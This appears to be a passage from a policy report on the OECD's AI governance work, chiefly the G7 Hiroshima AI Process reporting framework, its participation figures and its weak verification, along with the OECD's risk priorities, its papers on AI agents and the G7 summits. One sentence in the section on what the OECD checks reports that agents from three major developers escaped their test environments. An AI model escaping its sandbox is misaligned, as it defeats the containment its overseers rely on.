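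The group had 54 members from at least 21 countries, according to the meeting record (OECD, 2023). They included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, researchers who study catastrophic risks, and critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute. They disagreed about whether powerful models should be open source, whether human-level general AI was likely, and how much attention to give it compared with the harms of existing systems. But they agreed that the group should record these differences rather than force a consensus.

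The plan was to take stock of possible benefits, risks and policies and then choose priorities, with the help of a questionnaire. In November 2024, after surveying and consulting the members, the OECD published ten priorities of each kind. The ten risks were:

- more sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation, disinformation and fraud that damage democracy;
- races between developers who neglect safety;
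- harm from AI systems whose objectives don't match what people want;
- concentration of power in a few companies or countries;
- accidents in critical systems;
- invasive surveillance;
- governments that cannot keep up with the technology;
- systems too opaque for anyone to be held to account;
- greater inequality and poverty, including through lost jobs.

Several of the ten policy priorities respond directly to these risks. The group wanted clearer rules on who is liable for harm, limits on uses that cross "red lines", disclosure of key information about some systems, and risk management throughout a system's life. It also wanted governments to invest in safety research, reduce the pressure to race, prevent excessive concentration of power and help workers retrain. The other two priorities were to involve the public and pursue particular benefits of AI.

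A survey like this shows what a well-informed group worries about, but not how likely each danger is. It can also hide disagreement. A risk that every member considers fairly important may rank the same as one that half consider decisive and the rest dismiss, though the two call for different responses. A group recruited largely from rich countries may also underrate the risks that worry poorer ones. Some experts at the first meeting warned against making developing countries "standard takers" who receive rules written by others.

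The list is still fairly relevant in 2026, when races between developers, cyberattacks and systems that pursue the wrong objectives are all prominent in the debate. The policies are broad, however. "Mitigate race dynamics" is easy to endorse but gives a government little guidance on what to do when its own companies are in the race.

### AI agents and policy under uncertainty

The OECD's 2026 papers deal with more immediate problems. One, on possible paths for AI up to 2030, appeared in February, according to the OECD's list of publications for the India summit (OECD, 2026). Others are about AI agents, which can carry out a task of many steps without a person approving each one. The first of these, also from February, gave an overview of the field. Cormann said that, according to the paper, half of developers in recent surveys planned to use agents in their work, and security, privacy and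 accuracy needed to improve.

The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations*, published on 15 September 2026, draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and industries about their uses of agents, difficulties and safeguards. These interviews are better evidence of how organisations control agents in daily practice than surveys of intentions, but organisations that agree to an interview may be more careful than average and have reason to present their safeguards favourably. The OECD's blog post *Governing agentic AI* adds material from the reports that AI developers submit under the HAIP reporting framework.

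OECD.AI also publishes posts by outside experts, who do not speak for the OECD. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (July 2026), Lee Tiedrich, a professor and consultant, argues that current tests of AI often fail to predict how a system will behave in use. Scores can be inflated, and test conditions may differ from those in the real world. Better tests would give governments firmer evidence and let them act sooner.

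But governments may have to act before better tests exist. Catherine Régis, Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé discuss this problem in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on 4 December 2026. An ordinary risk assessment estimates how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. For many AI risks, nobody can estimate either with confidence. For instance, it may be clear that a model can help with some cyberattacks, but not how many more attacks will follow. A government that waits for firm evidence may get it too late to prevent the harm.

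The post presents a guide for policymakers, written with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide recommends that governments not only try to improve the forecasts but also reduce society's vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and keep their policies easy to change. For example, a hospital that can operate without its computers is better prepared for a cyberattack, whether it comes from an AI agent or a person.

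The argument works well for measures that are cheap or useful in any case, but less well for expensive ones. No government can protect everything, and deciding whether to spend first on hospitals, banks or the electricity grid still requires some judgement of what is likely to happen. Resilience also does not settle whether to restrict a dangerous model before its release, since some damage may be too great to recover from.

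### Work shared with other departments, and an outside view

Some of the OECD's best-known work on AI comes from other teams. The Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs has led much of the research on jobs, including the estimate that occupations at the highest risk of automation account for about 27% of employment in OECD countries. The German-funded programme on AI and work also covers innovation, productivity and skills. A separate team on AI and the future of skills produced the AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. The OECD released a trial version in June 2025 and left out a draft tenth scale for consciousness.

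Marietta Karamanli, a French member of parliament, considers this work as a whole in a report for the Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In a draft resolution adopted on 8 September 2026, the committee welcomed the OECD's tools for following policies, incidents and AI capabilities. The draft was written for the enlarged assembly, in which parliamentarians from other OECD countries regularly join the Council of Europe's own to debate the OECD. It expresses the view of the committee, not of the full assembly.

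Karamanli also asked for regional indicators and a scorecard, neither of which the OECD yet provides. The indicators would cover regions within countries, because a national average can hide a gap between a capital city and a remote district. The scorecard would compare how many employers consult workers before introducing AI, how many systems undergo a check on rights and working conditions, and what happens to wages, hours and health. The committee also wanted the OECD to distinguish AI that supports workers from AI that sets their pace and overrides their judgement.

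The praise deserves some caution because Karamanli agreed the topic with the OECD, met its senior officials in Paris and drew heavily on its publications, and because the report, unlike Aaronson, didn't test the tools' data. The requests are more revealing because the committee, like Aaronson, wanted to know what happens to people after a government or an employer adopts a policy, which a database of initiatives cannot show.

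## Work for the G7 and the AI summits

The G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the European Union also takes part, has no permanent staff, and its presidency rotates each year. Its governments often ask the OECD to prepare studies and tools for them. The Hiroshima AI Process, which they began in 2023 in response to generative AI, is the fullest example in AI policy. It started with a survey of governments and led to a public questionnaire for companies.

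### From a survey to a reporting framework

In May 2023, G7 leaders called for a quick review of the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The OECD sent their governments a questionnaire and published the results that September in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). G7 ministers welcomed the report as a first step and planned to use its list of risks and opportunities in later work.

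On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In a statement the same day, the G7 (2023) told ministers to finish a wider policy framework with the OECD and GPAI by the end of the year.

The G7 still had no way to tell who followed the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to develop one, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it over the summer, and the OECD presented the results to G7 governments on 18 September. Participants wanted fewer repeated questions,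 clearer terms and a better fit with other voluntary schemes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. There were also worries about confidential information.

The OECD launched the HAIP reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the main sessions of the AI summit in Paris. Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already pledged to report, according to the OECD (2025). All 13 reported that year, although Amazon filed six months after the first deadline. The OECD announced the first 19 reports that spring in *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

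The governments chose the subject and reviewed the draft, and the OECD designed the method. Some of the largest developers tested the questionnaire they would later fill in. Their testing probably made it more practical, but it also gave them some influence over what the public would learn.

### Who reports

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, and the second keeps the same seven themes:

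- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and keeping information secure;
- publishing information about AI systems;
- governing the organisation and handling incidents;
- showing which content comes from AI;
- investing in research on safety and risks to society;
- advancing human and global interests.

Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The table counts the reports on the OECD's public list up to 30 November 2026.

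| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

French organisations account for the whole increase. None reported in 2025 and ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Participation therefore seems to depend partly on how hard a government promotes the framework at home. No organisation based in Britain or Italy reported in either year, even though Italy's presidency commissioned the work.

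The total is also a poor measure of how many leading developers take part, since the list includes organisations such as a South Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google reported in both years, but Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and all the Chinese developers are missing. At least nine of the first 25 organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed a second report by the end of November 2026.

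### What the companies reported

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analyses 20 reports from the first round. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Many organisations described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which a model would need extra safeguards. Organisations also combined several layers of protection, such as filtering the training data, moderating outputs and releasing systems in stages.

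Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical methods such as watermarks, which mainly larger firms were testing. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced evaluations and to pay more attention to risks to society. That may reflect better practice, or only more staff to document it.

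The first findings from version 2.0 come from 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. Of these organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, according to a December post by the OECD. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they include agents in managing risk throughout a system's life.

Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. This matters because the same model can do more damage if it can make payments than if it can only draft text. Company size was not decisive, since one company that looked beyond the model was a micro-enterprise, which checks what each AI tool "could do without human action".

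These figures cover only what organisations chose to describe. The six that reported no specific practices for identifying agent risks may have some, and the eight that reported broad assessments may not always carry them out well. The sample is also too small and self-selected to represent the industry. Even so, fewer than a third of these volunteers describe assessing the whole system, and the share is unlikely to be higher among companies that do not report.

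### Version 2.0 and the EU AI Act

The G7 (2025) encouraged the OECD to make participation easier, and the OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026. Organisations now report as model developers, application developers or deployers (those that put AI systems to use) and can focus on the questions that suit their role. The new version also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in the OECD.AI catalogue.

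The format also changed, and several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, according to *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 OECD post by Rendtorff-Smith and two colleagues. Readers can therefore count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one applies it.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 of them had reported by the end of November. Mistral AI and Amazon were among those that had not. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but will now include those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

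Many companies must also comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Developers of general-purpose models can use an associated code of practice to show that they comply. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compared version 2.0 with the Act and the code. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions relate to requirements in the EU rules, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly. About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partly with the EU rules.

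A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it in its OECD report, but relying on the OECD report to satisfy the EU is riskier. The EU rules impose legal duties, and a voluntary report doesn't show that a company has met them, as the OECD states in its terms. For a company that already has the EU evidence, the framework mainly adds publicity, since anyone can read the whole report.

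### What the OECD checks

The main objection to the framework is that companies volunteer for it and write their own reports. The OECD does little to check these reports. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat would verify that an organisation was based in an eligible country, that it had answered every question and that its links worked. It could ask for unpublished supporting information but would not assess the substance of the report. Under the terms on the current website, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them.

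Under the pilot's rules, the OECD could remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report. But the Secretariat does not investigate what companies write, so it would probably need a journalist, a regulator or an employee to expose the problem first.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), is the main outside assessment of the first round. They reviewed 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and conducted interviews. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused more on its models. These differences made it hard to compare companies' safeguards.

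The answers were also hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some developers under close public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and linked to their own policy documents, which they can change later. Part of the problem was the wording of the questions, many of which covered whether a company did something but not how.

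Bogen and colleagues still considered the framework valuable. Their publisher, Brookings, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author had moved from Brookings to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. These ties are a reason for caution about the praise, but they make the criticism of large developers more credible.

Even an accurate report may show little about whether a safeguard works. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all filed reports on how they manage risk, but agents from all three have escaped their test environments.

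Defenders of the framework make the more modest argument that a common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare than separate policy documents would, and that one report can draw on work done for several sets of rules. Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (July 2026) that conflicting national rules are a major obstacle to responsible AI and that companies need a common framework. Salesforce reports under the framework and helped revise it, so it has an interest in this argument. CeSIA has no software to sell, and its comparison supports the claim that companies can reuse their work.

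Some participants also found the process useful internally, because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. But the participants interviewed after the first round strongly opposed ranking the reports, which they thought would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. This weakens the argument from comparability, because a company with strong safeguards gains little from describing them if nobody may judge one report better than another.

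The low cost is an advantage, especially for small firms, but it does not make the reports more reliable. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts an independent auditor has examined, who did the audit and what it found. This would help readers judge a report without requiring the OECD to inspect companies itself, which a division of about 20 people has neither the staff nor the authority to do.

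### Tasks and attendance at the summits

The OECD had a smaller part in the first AI summits, at Bletchley in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI, in which the OECD had an advisory role but no control. The resulting *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the OECD among the bodies that nominated its expert advisory panel, along with the UN, the EU and 30 countries.

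The G7 commissioned the OECD's new reporting framework, which the OECD presented at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

Cormann gave a keynote speech at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The OECD also helped organise sessions there on food systems, transparency and open-source tools for safe AI, according to the OECD (2026), and timed several papers to coincide with the summit. These contributions drew attention to its work, but the summit had not assigned them. The GPAI Council, which met there, gave the Secretariat some direction. Ministers wanted the reporting framework to be easier to use and to attract more participants.

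The G7 gave the OECD clearer tasks in 2026, mostly before the leaders met. At their meeting in Paris on 29 May, the G7's digital ministers praised the revised reporting framework and called for more participation (G7, 2026). They were also developing a tool with the OECD to help small businesses judge whether they are ready to use AI, and they planned talks with the OECD and others on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

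The leaders met at Évian in the French Alps on 15–17 June. The OECD took part "for specific sessions", President Emmanuel Macron said in remarks published by the G7 Research Group. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share information about the most advanced models. The OECD's task in that statement was to report, with the International Monetary Fund, on how national policies contribute to global economic imbalances.

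The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended the G7 leaders' discussions on AI, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The OECD has long experience of comparing policies and collecting data, but it has little to offer in a negotiation over who may use a powerful model, because governments can settle that directly with one another and with the companies.

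### The United States and China

The United States has generally resisted new international rules on AI. It declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the summit. It has been more willing to accept voluntary reporting, and it joined the other G7 members in praising the revised framework in May 2026. The G7 declaration describes a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks and contains no binding duties for AI developers.

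This suits the OECD's usual methods but limits how far the framework can develop. The G7 works by consensus, so the United States could block a proposal to make reports compulsory or have inspectors check them. The United States also takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have a large say in what the group next asks the OECD to do. If it loses interest, the OECD could continue the framework through GPAI, but with less political pressure on American companies to report.

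China is a harder problem because it belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI and does not adhere to the Recommendation, so developers based there are not eligible to report. The OECD can collect news of incidents involving Chinese systems and invite Chinese experts to its meetings, but it cannot offer China an equal say in the rules. Other forums can include both China and the United States. For example, China nominated a member of the panel for the safety report. But cooperation may be getting harder in those forums too, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is about the division between the two countries.

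The G7 has tried to involve more countries through the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, which had 57 countries when Bogen and colleagues wrote. The eligibility rules prevented organisations from 13 of them, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, from reporting. The OECD and the G7 could change the rules to admit these organisations, but that would not bring in Chinese developers, because China is not in the Friends Group either.
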